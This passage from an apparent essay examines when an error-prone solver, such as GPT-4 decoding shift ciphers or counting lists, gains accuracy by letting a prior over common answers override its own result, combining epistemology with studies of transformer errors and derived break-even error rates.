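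Even if Titelbaum is right, his argument has limited force against using a prior, for two reasons. First, the example stipulates that the correct answer is obvious enough for Ben's slip to count as a failure of rationality. Titelbaum doesn't commit himself on whether rationality can also require answers that a person can't work out. If it can't, the argument may not cover a solver like GPT-4, which decoded only 13% of the scrambled sentences. Second, Titelbaum is assessing whether a person's beliefs contain a flaw, and he explicitly isn't recommending that people adopt only flawless beliefs. But someone deciding what to write down, who may be in either Greg's or Ben's position, needs a recommendation.

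Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, holds that a logical truth itself justifies believing it, whether or not it seems true, and that no evidence of a person's own fallibility can remove this justification. On this view, people can be rational and still badly wrong about the world around them, but not about logic. Smithies supports this with the case of a deceiving demon, whose victim can be perfectly rational while seeing things that aren't there, but becomes less rational by believing contradictions that the demon makes seem true. Smithies argues only about logic but thinks the same reasons extend to other truths that people can know by reasoning alone, which would include arithmetic.

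Smithies also discusses an example from Christensen that seems to count against this view. Someone has proved a fairly complex theorem, checked the proof several times, and must decide whether to bet their house against a nickel that it is correct. If the house is worth $300,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of a mistake is below one in six million, and few people are that reliable. Smithies answers that ideal standards of rationality, which ignore human limitations, require taking the bet, while ordinary standards, which allow for those limitations, require turning it down.

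This gives defenders of a prior most of the support they need, because they are asking what an unreliable solver should do, and Smithies agrees that by ordinary standards it should allow for its own mistakes. The distinction between ordinary and ideal standards is common. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* reports that a very popular view among Bayesians is that certainty about all logical truths is a correct requirement as long as it applies to an ideally rational person.

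Other philosophers go further and argue that even an ideal reasoner should sometimes doubt its own reasoning. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) asks what a reasoner who never makes mistakes should believe about its own perfection, since it might not know that it is perfect. *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt* (2012) describes a man who believes a claim and then gets evidence that a drug has made him unreliable. Intuitively, he should lower his confidence in the claim to 50% at most. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* argues that even an infallible reasoner would be dogmatic to ignore evidence that it had made a mistake. If these arguments succeed, they undermine the ideal standard as well, but the case for a prior doesn't depend on them because it concerns solvers that do make mistakes.

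### Treating one's own results as readings

A simple alternative to the view that the input decides everything is that people should be as confident in a result as they expect to be reliable. Someone who gets 90% of sums of a certain kind right should be 90% confident in the next one. Roger White states a rule of this kind in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), though he also raises difficulties for it. Under the rule, people treat their own answers like thermometer readings and consider how accurate the source usually is.

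People who follow this rule can reply to Titelbaum that, as far as either can tell, Greg and Ben are in the same position. Each has done the sum, has a result and knows how often such results are right, so both can follow a rule about reliability. A rule on which Greg stands firm and Ben gives way would produce perfect answers if both managed to follow it, but neither can use it to find out which one he is.

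However, the rule should use how often the solver is right when it gets this particular result, which may differ from its overall reliability. The hurried decoder, choosing between only "changed" and "chanted", gets about 95% of the words right overall. With that figure, the rule would give 95% confidence in a result of "chanted". Yet only 15% of the decoder's "chanted" results are correct, because the word is so rare that most of them are slips. A result of "changed" is correct 99.9% of the time. The posterior P(y | s), with y the same as s, gives how often a particular result is correct, so a solver that calibrates its confidence fully will end up using the prior, whether or not it thinks in those terms.

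### What counts as the solver's evidence

Both sides can accept all the mathematics. If y* is the correct answer, then

- P(y* | x) = 1
- P(y* | x, s) = 1
- P(y* | s) is usually below 1 for a solver that makes mistakes

The input x determines the answer, so each possible answer has probability 0 or 1 given x, and adding the signal s changes nothing. Given s alone, several answers remain possible. The disagreement is about which of these probabilities describes the solver's situation. Titelbaum and Smithies count both the input and the answer that follows from it as evidence. People who calibrate to their own reliability count only what the solver has managed to extract from the input. McCoy and colleagues condition on the input when they say that probability should not matter in a deterministic task, and a grader with the answer sheet can do the same.

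Going by the input means giving a probability of 1 to whatever answer the input implies. A solver can't choose its answers this way, because it has to compute what the input implies. An unreliable solver that tries to go by the input will give whatever answer it computes, even when that answer is wrong. In practice, the alternative to using a prior is trusting every result, and which of the two gives more correct answers depends on how often the results are wrong.

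The signal can include more than the final result. A diner may remember the total on the bill as well as the computed share, and a decoder can see that the encoded word has seven letters and begins with "p". Anything else the solver can reliably work out from the input also belongs in its evidence, and each addition tends to leave fewer candidates to choose between using the prior. If the solver could work out everything reliably, only the correct answer would remain, and the two views of its evidence would agree.

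Looking again is therefore often better than relying on a prior. In the cipher, "chanted" and "changed" differ only in the fifth letter, which the decoder could check in a few seconds. Savage's question about whether thinking is worth the effort applies here, since checking is worthwhile only if it could reveal a mistake and the harm avoided would justify the effort. Hume's mathematicians had reason to grow more confident each time they went over a proof because they might have noticed an error they had missed before, but a solver that repeats the same computation and makes the same slip learns nothing from the second attempt.

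## What counts as noise in a network that repeats itself exactly

The argument for using a prior depends on how often a solver's computation gives each result. It fits a hurried person, who might decode a word correctly in the morning and get it wrong in the afternoon, but applies less obviously to a language model. The model's parameters are fixed after training, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. A critic can say that such a system has no noise for a prior to correct, only a fixed procedure that gets some inputs right and others wrong.

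### Running one prompt a thousand times

In practice, models vary a little at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, reports that a large Qwen model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

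The cause is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so the total of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one is more probable. But the same batch always gives the same results. When the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical.

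The critic is therefore right about the network itself. The remaining variation depends on who else is using the server, and removing it would not have enabled GPT-4 to decode a cipher with a shift of two.

### Different questions with the same result

But a likelihood doesn't require one question to give different results on different days. It only requires different questions to give the same result. Write f for the network's fixed computation, so that the internal signal for an input x is s = f(x). The likelihood is then

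P(s | y) = Σ P(x | y), summed over the inputs x for which f(x) = s

The probability of a signal s given the correct answer y is the share of inputs with correct answer y that produce s. Each input always produces the same signal, so the only thing that varies is which input arrives.

Suppose a network returns "30" for 900 of every 1,000 lists of 30 letters, for 300 of every 1,000 lists of 29, and for no others. If the two lengths are equally common, 900 of every 1,200 results of "30" are correct, or 75%. If lists of 30 are three times as common, 90% are correct. A result of "30" therefore leaves the correct answer uncertain, even though the network treats each list the same way every time. Internal noise in a fixed network means that inputs giving the same signal do not all have the same correct answer.

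Numerical analysts reason about rounding in a similar way. A computer normally rounds a given sum the same way each time, but *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) models the rounding errors as random variables that average zero, because worst-case guarantees are too pessimistic in practice. It describes the further assumption of independent errors as useful, "if not always realistic". *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015) extends the idea beyond rounding to the uncertainty that comes from computation itself in problems with one well-defined answer.

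Ciphers are a harder case. Many lists have 29 letters, but only one rot-13 string decodes to a given sentence. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, that string always gives the same signal, so every likelihood is either 0 or 1. A solver with a complete table of its own errors could look up the right sentence from the signal, unless two strings had led to the same signal. No solver has such a table, but at best it might know that in words of a certain kind it writes "t" instead of "g" about once in twenty times. That is a frequency over many words, so the likelihood for any one word is an estimate based on similar words.

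The estimate depends on which cases count as similar. GPT-4 was so much better at rot-13 than at most other shifts that its average performance across all of them would be a poor predictor of its performance on any one shift.

### Where the errors come from

The simplest source of error is a mapping the network has learned imperfectly. If the training text contains few examples of a shift of two, the network may learn a function that matches the rule on some inputs but not on others.

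Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, make a related point about brains. Neuroscientists usually attribute variable behaviour to noise in the nervous system or the outside world. The paper adds a third cause, fixed computations that are only approximately right. In its example, a politician gets weekly approval ratings from two polling companies, one that asks 900 people and one that asks 100. The best estimate gives the first company nine times the weight of the second. If true approval stays at 60%, that estimate will typically miss by about 1.5 percentage points, while a plain average of the two polls will miss by about 2.6. The plain average does worse because it applies the same wrong weights every week, not because it adds randomness to the polls.

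A second source is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer, the type of network behind these models, combines information from different tokens. Each attention head, one of many units that do this in parallel, scores every token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the token's score and the sum runs over all n tokens. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no weight can exceed exp(δ)/n. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the scores in a transformer with a finite vocabulary do stay within fixed limits, so every weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows.

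They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused on the right item at those sizes but spread out as they kept doubling the set. On a piece of code about 4,000 tokens long, the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, had an average δ of 5.7, which would limit the largest weight to about 7%. The largest δ was 14.8, for which the formula sets no practical limit at this length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls this spreading "attention fading" and proposes a replacement for softmax that keeps more weight on the important tokens. When every weight is small, changing one token barely alters the weighted sum, so long inputs with different correct answers can produce nearly the same internal state.

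Interference can give different inputs exactly the same internal state. A network represents features of its input, such as whether a text mentions a dog, as directions in the space of its activations. When it has more features than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which two features share a single number. The number is 1 if only the first feature is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. If both are present, they cancel and the number is again 0. No later calculation that uses only this number can tell whether both features are present or neither is.

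Suppose each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other. Then 81% of inputs have neither feature and 1% have both, so when the number is 0, "neither" is correct about 99% of the time. The decoder in the example reads 0 as "neither", which is the better guess as long as the features are rare. Nothing in this system is random, but the choice between the two answers still depends entirely on the prior.

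Training can also adapt a network to its own interference. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) examines a small network that handles 100 features, each present 2% of the time. When one feature is active, its signal leaks into the outputs of the others, which should be zero. The trained network gives only about 81% of the correct output for an active feature, which reduces the leakage into all the inactive ones.

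Interference is worse between things that have more in common. Ku and colleagues report that vision-language models, when asked about several objects in a picture, sometimes attach the colour of one to the shape of another. The models tend to make more errors on pictures with more potential for such mix-ups.

The last source is true randomness, which enters when a model samples its tokens at a temperature above zero. If the model gives the correct letter a probability of 95% at each of seven positions, it will spell the whole word correctly only about 70% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always get this word right. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but not the other sources of error.

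### Why repetition leaves some errors in place

If a network always counts one item too many, its error rate is 100%, but a solver that knows about this bias can subtract one and always be right. It doesn't need a prior, because each correct answer leads to a different signal. If the network instead adds one on only half the lists, depending on some detail that the solver can't detect, its error rate is halved, but a signal of 30 could now mean either 29 or 30, and a prior can help to choose between them. A prior is therefore useful when different correct answers lead to the same signal, and a high error rate alone doesn't show that they do.

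A solver that is unaware of its bias doesn't benefit from the bias being correctable, because it is uncertain about the correct answer either way.

*Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* (2022) distinguishes bias, which shifts answers consistently away from the truth, from variability, which makes repeated answers to the same problem differ. At temperature zero, a language model has essentially no variability in this sense. But it can still err in different directions on different inputs, so a correction that fixes one answer may worsen another.

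Independent random errors tend to cancel, which is why redundancy works against them. Karbasi, Salavati and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Networks Built from Unreliable Components*, studied a memory network whose units were all randomly faulty. Because the units checked one another, the network could still recall stored patterns with very few errors if damage to the input stayed below a threshold. A little internal noise sometimes helped by moving the network out of states where a noiseless version got stuck.

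Beck and colleagues simulated a network of randomly firing neurons that locates an object by combining sight and sound. With the right connections, adding neurons made the effect of this randomness negligible, but when the connections gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, no number of extra neurons could make up for the lost accuracy. Similarly, running a language model again at temperature zero repeats its mistake. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one can remove the randomness of sampling, but not an error that makes the wrong answer the most probable.

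Errors within a single answer may be related too. If each of c steps failed independently with probability r, accuracy would be (1 − r)^c. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this formula fits badly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which reason before answering, on eight deterministic tasks, including reversing lists and adding long numbers. They attribute the poor fit to slight differences between the model's parameters and those of an ideal model, which are the same at every step. In their account, small errors in attention build up, and the model outputs a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. The size of the total error varies across possible inputs, but the network's output for any one input stays the same, whatever the temperature. This variation across inputs is noise in the sense defined above.

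Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. With two directions it becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

If r is 0.0001, Raju and Netrapalli's curve gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A solver with independent slips that also scored 63% at length 100 would score 79% at length 50 and 40% at length 200, so their curve stays high for longer and then drops faster. It described most of their results well, over about 200,000 prompts. However, a version with uncorrelated small attention errors fitted about equally well, so the data support the build-up to a threshold more clearly than the correlation between errors.

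### Decoding seven-letter words

The most detailed study of these errors in ciphers is *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024). They asked what kind of reasoning models do when they write out intermediate steps. Each question was a single seven-letter word in a shift cipher. Every word was two GPT-4 tokens long, so differences in how the model splits words could not affect the results. They scored the words with GPT-2 and chose five groups evenly spaced in log probability, from the most probable, with words like "mariner" and "shrines", to the least probable, with strings like "xcbrouw". GPT-4 decoded 100 words from each group at each of the 25 possible shifts. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

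GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when asked for the answer directly. It averaged 32% when prompted to decode one letter at a time and write each one down. It did better, though still imperfectly, with a prompt that listed the position of every letter in the alphabet and told it to do the shift as arithmetic. The last test replaced the letters with numbers, so GPT-4 received one sequence of numbers and had to return another. The arithmetic was the same, and its scores were close to perfect at every shift.

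With letters, accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered at the highest shifts. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to the number of places the model has to move along the alphabet. It can undo a shift of 25 by going forward one place instead of back 25, so a shift of n takes n or 26 − n steps, whichever is smaller. If each step can go wrong, accuracy should fall towards the middle of the range. If each step is 98% reliable, for example, a solver would get all seven letters right 87% of the time at a shift of 1 and 18% of the time at a shift of 12. These steps happen inside the network, not in the written chain, which has one line per letter.

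Accuracy jumped at a shift of thirteen, even though that shift needs the most steps. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump to memorisation, since rot-13 is so common online. The probability of the answer also mattered. At a shift of thirteen, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. A regression on all the GPT-4 results found significant effects for the probability of the output, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps, but not for the probability of the enciphered input. McCoy and colleagues' earlier argument predicts this difference between output and input.

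Some of the errors were systematic. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often wrote the letter it would have reached by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. With a shift of 20, the cipher letter "u" stands for "a", which is six places forward, but going six places back gives "o". If GPT-4 had always made this mistake at that shift, moving every letter of its output twelve places forward would have corrected it. But it made the mistake only sometimes, so an "o" in its output could be correct or could stand for "a".

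GPT-4 did better at temperature zero than at temperature one, so sampling added some of the noise. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that setting the temperature to zero can't remove the rest, because temperature affects only the choice of token and not the hidden steps before it.

They also told GPT-4 to work through the letters but write an asterisk in place of each one, and its accuracy dropped to about the level of answering directly. Putting mistakes in the prompt's worked example made little difference. GPT-4 evidently relied on the decoded letters it had written to reach its final answer.

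### When the written steps and the final answer disagree

Those letters make part of the model's computation visible, much like the hurried decoder's page. If they spell "staz", the final answer should be "staz", but a model that favours common words may write "stay". That is a mistake if the word really was "staz", and a successful correction if the last letter was a slip. Prabhakar and colleagues counted both kinds of case for the most and least probable words at two shifts. There were 100 words in each row:

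| Words | Shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Least probable | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Most probable | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Least probable | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of four, GPT-4 would have gotten 26 probable words right by copying out the letters written in its steps, but it got 53 right. On the improbable words, copying would have given 21 correct answers, and GPT-4 got 8. Departing from the steps doubled its score on probable words and cut it by more than half on improbable ones, as one would expect if a prior had influenced the answer.

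Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 relies too much on the probability of the output. They report that its final answers were generally less accurate than its written steps, especially on rare words. But their counts for these two shifts are more favourable to the model. The final answers were more accurate than the steps in three of the four rows. At a shift of four, with equal numbers of common and rare words, the steps were correct for 47 of 200 words and the final answers for 61.

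Some of this improvement may not come from a prior. At a shift of thirteen, GPT-4 reached the correct improbable word despite wrong steps 19 times, compared with once at a shift of four. A preference for common words can't explain correct answers like "xcbrouw". Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised rot-13 well enough to go straight from the cipher to the answer, which would have given it a second source of information besides the letters it had written out. The results for a shift of four are therefore better evidence of a prior.

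### Noise or missing competence

A critic could accept all of this and still object to the word "noise". Calling an accountant's sums noisy implies that the accountant knows how to add. If a network gives wrong answers because it never learned the rule, its errors come from a lack of competence, and calling them noise wrongly suggests that they are due to chance.

GPT-4's results partly support this objection. Without written steps, GPT-4 could decode only the three shifts that are common online, which looks more like knowledge of particular ciphers than a general method with occasional slips. Veličković and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, contrary to common belief, networks don't contain circuits that perform the same sharp computation on any input, because attention must eventually spread out as inputs get longer. On this view, a network that finds the largest of 16 items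 hasn't learned to find the largest item in a list of any length.

Raju and Netrapalli think accumulated noise explains many failures on long tasks better than other researchers' proposals that reasoning collapses or that transformers can't combine simple operations. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, they put an explicit algorithm in the prompt so that the models didn't need to work out a method. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, along the curve that their formula predicts. Prompted to label each digit with its place value, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels presumably helped it attend to the right digits, although the prompt also prescribed a particular method of multiplication.

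Their account failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers. They suspect that the model used different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a single algorithm, the formula fitted again. An erratic choice of method is closer than a small error in attention to what the critic means by missing competence.

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour seen in a test. Ku and colleagues apply the distinction to language models and warn that a failure may reflect the wording of the question or the method of testing. GPT-4's near-perfect scores on number sequences show that it was competent at one part of the task, the arithmetic of every shift. Decoding a word also requires converting letters to positions and back, which the number version left out. The number version also removed any pull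 towards familiar words, since the correct answers were arbitrary sequences of numbers. Errors persisted even when the prompt listed every letter's position, so a lack of knowledge about the alphabet can't explain all of the remaining errors.

A prior is used in the same way whether mismatches between signals and correct answers come from slips or from ignorance, because the probability of each answer given the signal depends on how often that signal occurs with each correct answer. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, since labels and written steps can help a model that knows the method, while a model that doesn't may need further training.

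GPT-4 can also reach a correct answer without decoding the word correctly. At a shift of four, it gave the right answer for 34 common words after writing down the wrong letters. It must still have gotten some information from the cipher, or it couldn't have picked "mariner" out of thousands of common words.

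## The error rate at which a prior begins to pay

A solver overrides its internal signal when it gives the answer its prior favours instead of the one the signal indicates. This corrects the answer if the solver has made a mistake and introduces an error if it hasn't, so overriding helps on average only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. The break-even error rate is the solver's error rate at which these gains and losses balance. Below that rate, the solver gets more questions right by trusting its signal, and above it by overriding.

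Suppose for now that the prior matches the task distribution, so that an answer with a prior of 10% is correct on 10% of the questions people ask. A prior learned from web text may not match that distribution, which would change the thresholds.

### Deriving the threshold

Take a task with K possible answers. Whatever the correct answer is, the solver's signal is wrong on a share e of the questions. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 answers. Now say that the signal indicates an answer s, and that another answer r is R times as common as s. To compare the two, multiply each one's likelihood by its prior, counting the prior of s as 1:

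- s is correct and the solver read it correctly: (1 − e) × 1
- r is correct and the solver misread it as s: e / (K − 1) × R

Answering r is the better bet when the second product is larger, which means that

R × e / (K − 1) > 1 − e

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 and collecting the terms in e gives

e > (K − 1) / (K − 1 + R)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Under these assumptions, every wrong answer is equally likely to be misread as s, so the solver needs to consider only the most common alternative.

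As an illustration, take a task with two answers, where one is correct on 90% of the questions and the other on 10%. If the signal indicates the rare answer, K is 2 and R is 9, so the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. These are the results for 1,000 questions at an error rate on either side of it:

| | Error rate 5% | Error rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Signal indicates the rare answer, and it is correct | 95 | 80 |
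| Signal indicates the rare answer, but the common one is correct | 45 | 180 |
| Correct answers if the solver trusts every signal | 950 | 800 |
| Correct answers if it overrides every rare signal | 900 | 900 |

At an error rate of 5%, overriding the signal corrects 45 mistakes but changes 95 right answers to wrong ones, so it is better to follow the signal. At 20%, overriding corrects 180 mistakes and spoils 80 right answers, which raises average accuracy from 80% to 90%. However, accuracy rises from 80% to 100% only on questions with the common answer, and falls from 80% to zero on questions with the rare answer.

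The solver now gives the common answer to every question, so looking at the input makes no difference. This can happen because, with only two possible answers, the prior determines either every response or none. With more possible answers, a solver may override some signals and follow others.

When the signal indicates the common answer, R is 1/9 and the threshold is 90%. A moderately unreliable solver should therefore change rare answers to common ones but not the reverse.

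A solver doesn't need to know its error rate precisely. In this example, overriding changes average accuracy by the error rate minus 10 percentage points, so it gains two points at an error rate of 12% and loses two at 8%. A solver close to the threshold therefore loses little accuracy if it misjudges which side it is on.

The derivation also assumes that the solver is equally reliable on both answers. If it isn't, its error rate on questions with the common answer matters most, because those are the errors an override corrects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have the rare answer, and a solver gets 20% of those wrong but only 1% of the other 900. Its signal would indicate the rare answer correctly 80 times and wrongly nine times, so it should trust the signal. McCoy and colleagues raise the possibility that language models are better at common answers because they have had more training on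 them. If so, a rare result deserves more trust, since the model would probably have got a common answer right.

### Why more possible answers raise the threshold

These are the break-even error rates for several values of K and R:

| Possible answers | R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 26 | 93% | 71% | 20% | 0.25% |
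| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 91% | 9.1% |

The more possible answers there are, the less likely any particular mistake is. If a solver with 1,000 possible answers gets s when the correct answer is r, it has made one of 999 possible mistakes, each with a 1 in 999 share of the errors if all are equally likely. So r must be much more common than s to outweigh the solver's result.

By the same reasoning, the lottery ticket in Christensen's example probably won. No losing total is more common than the winning one, so R is 1. With a million possible totals, the threshold is almost 100%, far above the 5% error rate in the addition.

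A high error rate isn't enough to justify an override, as one of McCoy and colleagues' tests helps to show. They picked correct answers at random from the whole numbers below 1,000 and used the same answers for two linear functions. GPT-4 scored 44% on multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and zero on multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no special use.

No answer in this test was much more common than any other, so R was about 1. If GPT-4's errors on the temperature conversion were spread evenly over as few as 100 numbers, the threshold would be about 99%, far above its error rate of 56%. On the other function its answers were always wrong, so any other number would have been at least as likely to be right. But a prior that treats all the numbers alike doesn't indicate which one to choose.

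### Miscounting by one

Real mistakes are rarely spread evenly. Someone who miscounts a list of 30 is more likely to get 29 than 74. To allow for this, write q for the share of the solver's mistakes on r that come out as s. The chance of misreading r as s is then e × q, and the same steps as before give

e > 1 / (1 + qR)

Evenly spread errors are the case where q is 1/(K − 1), which turns this back into the earlier formula.

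Suppose that a solver's miscounts are always off by exactly one, and are as likely to be too high as too low. Half of its mistakes on lists of 30 then come out as 29, so q is 1/2 and the threshold is

2 / (2 + R)

In McCoy and colleagues' collection of web pages, 30 is at least twice as common as 29. If R is exactly 2, the threshold is 50%. The solver should then change a 29 to a 30 only if it miscounts at least half of all lists and lists of 30 come up twice as often as lists of 29 among the questions.

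Even then, either answer would more likely be wrong than right. If lists of 28 items are as common as lists of 29, a result of 29 at a 50% error rate leaves a 20% chance that the list has 28 items, a 40% chance that it has 29 and a 40% chance that it has 30.

The ratio of 2 is only a minimum. If it were 5, the threshold would be 29%, and if it were 10, about 17%.

Some round numbers are far more common than their neighbours. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British speech and writing from the late twentieth century. The first three columns below give or follow from their counts, and the last applies the formula for miscounts of one:

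| Round number | Neighbour | Ratio | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (14,819 uses) | 99 (881 uses) | 16.8 | 10.6% |
| 100 | 101 (429 uses) | 34.5 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 (6,975 uses) | 999 (182 uses) | 38.3 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 (54 uses) | 129 | 1.5% |

A solver that miscounts 8% of lists should change a count of 101 to 100 but keep a count of 99, because people write 99 about twice as often as 101.

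Woodin and colleagues also help to explain why 100 stands out more than 30. Their statistical model controls for people using smaller numbers more often. In it, a number is more frequent if it is a small multiple of 10, 20, 25 or 50, or of one of these multiplied by a power of ten. These effects add up, and 100 is a small multiple of all four, while 30 is a multiple only of 10.

These ratios probably overstate the case for overriding an exact count, because some uses of "100" come from rounding. As Woodin and colleagues point out, a speaker may say that 100 people attended a lecture when there were 99.

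A solver whose error rate is above the threshold would answer 30 whenever it counted 29, 30 or 31, so its accuracy would spike at 30 and at other round numbers that are common enough. McCoy and colleagues often found spikes at multiples of ten when they asked models to count words. But a solver that overrode its counts too readily would produce the same spikes, so they don't show whether a model makes errors often enough to justify overriding its counts.

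The direction of the mistakes also matters. A solver that sometimes misses an item but never counts one twice can get 29 from a list of 30, but can't get 31. All its mistakes on lists of 30 give 29, so q is 1 and the threshold for changing 29 to 30 falls to 1/(1 + R), or 33% if R is 2. The solver should never change 31 to 30, however common 30 is.

### Misreading one letter

For text, the ratio between a common answer and a rare one can be much larger. Suppose a decoder works letter by letter, gets each letter wrong with probability e, and is equally likely to misread it as any of the other 25. It arrives at a sentence that would be far more common with one letter changed. The other letters fit both sentences equally well, so they cancel out of the comparison. With q equal to 1/25, the threshold is

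25 / (25 + R)

The error rate per letter is e, and R is the ratio of how common two whole sentences are. Suppose that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is 10,000 times as common as the same sentence ending in "owl". The threshold is then about 0.25%, or one letter in 400. A decoder that gets 99% of letters right has an error rate of 1%, about four times the threshold. If it reads "owl", there is about an 80% chance that the word is "own".

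By contrast, a solver that counts 99% of lists correctly and is never off by more than one has reason to change 29 to 30 only if 30 is at least about 200 times as common. Using a prior can therefore be justified for decoding sentences at error rates where it isn't for counting. The threshold is higher for sentences because a letter can be misread in more ways, but the difference in how common two candidate sentences are is large enough to outweigh this.

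McCoy and colleagues' sentences give a rough idea of how large R can be. GPT-2's average log probabilities for the high-probability and medium-probability sets differ by 27.9, which is a ratio of more than a trillion to one if the logarithms are natural. But the sentences in each pair differ in several words (four in the bridge example). If four is typical, each changed word accounts for a factor of about 1,000, which would put the threshold for a one-letter slip at 2.4%. McCoy and colleagues limited how improbable these replacement words could be, so a factor of 10,000 is plausible for something as odd as "a bridge of their owl".

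If the common sentence differs in two letters, the decoder must have made two mistakes to miss it. With independent mistakes, the condition for overriding becomes

R × (e / 25)² > (1 − e)²

Taking the square root of both sides and rearranging as before gives a threshold of 25 / (25 + √R). When R is 10,000, the threshold is 20% for two letters, compared with 0.25% for one. For d letters, the dth root of R replaces the square root.

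This limits how far a prior should pull an answer away from the input. If a famous quotation is a trillion times as common as the correct sentence and differs from it in 80 letters, the threshold error rate is about 95%. A decoder that picked letters at random would be wrong 96% of the time, so a decoder should answer with the quotation only if it has learned almost nothing from the cipher. Answering with Hamlet's soliloquy, as GPT-4 did, would make sense only in roughly that situation.

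Some wrong letters can also be more likely than others. In rot-13, "g" and "t" stand for each other, so a decoder that copies the fifth letter of "punatrq" without shifting it turns "changed" into "chanted". Suppose "changed" is 99 times as common as "chanted", as in the example of the hurried decoder. The break-even error rate would be 1% if every error on that letter were a failure to shift it, but about 20% if errors were spread evenly over the 25 wrong letters. An overall error rate of, say, 5% is therefore not enough to determine whether a solver should override "chanted" with "changed".

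A solver's error rate can be above the threshold on one cipher and below it on another, because shifts that take more steps tend to produce more errors, as Prabhakar and colleagues found. If each step along the alphabet fails once in 1,000 times, about 0.1% of letters come out wrong at a shift of one and 1.2% at a shift of twelve. If failed letters are spread evenly and the ratio is 10,000, the decoder should keep "owl" at a shift of one and change it to "own" at a shift of twelve.

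The letter-by-letter model doesn't describe all of GPT-4's mistakes. In McCoy and colleagues' test with altered sentences, GPT-4 decoded "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". Misreading individual letters can't turn a five-letter word into a three-letter one. In another sentence, it turned "independent" into "impending" and "Indonesia" into "Indianapolis". The wrong words share letters with the correct ones, but to calculate when GPT-4 should override its decoding, we would need the frequencies of such whole-word confusions, not an error rate per letter.

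### Taking a second reading

A solver above the threshold can sometimes do better by computing the answer again. In the two-answer example with a 20% error rate, suppose the solver takes two independent readings and both indicate the rare answer. The products are:

- for the rare answer, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064
- for the common answer, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036

If both readings give the rare answer, its probability is 64%, up from 31% with one reading, so the signal should be accepted. If the two readings disagree, they cancel, and the common answer keeps its prior probability of 90%.

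Each reading that indicates the rare answer multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 − e)/e, which is 4 here. One reading isn't enough to overcome prior odds of 9 to 1, but two agreeing readings multiply the odds by 16. In general, when n readings agree, the break-even rate is

(K − 1) / (K − 1 + R^(1/n))

For two answers and R = 9, the error rate at which a prior begins to help rises from 10% with one reading to 25% with two. For the single misread letter with a ratio of 10,000, it rises from 0.25% to 20%. The formula has the same form as for sentences that differ in several letters because, in both cases, the more common answer can be correct only if the solver has made several mistakes.

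More readings improve the results further, but the prior is still useful. In the table, a solver without a prior picks the majority answer and breaks ties with a coin toss, while a solver with a prior picks the answer with the highest posterior.

| Independent readings | Accuracy without the prior | Accuracy with the prior | Accuracy on the rare answer with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
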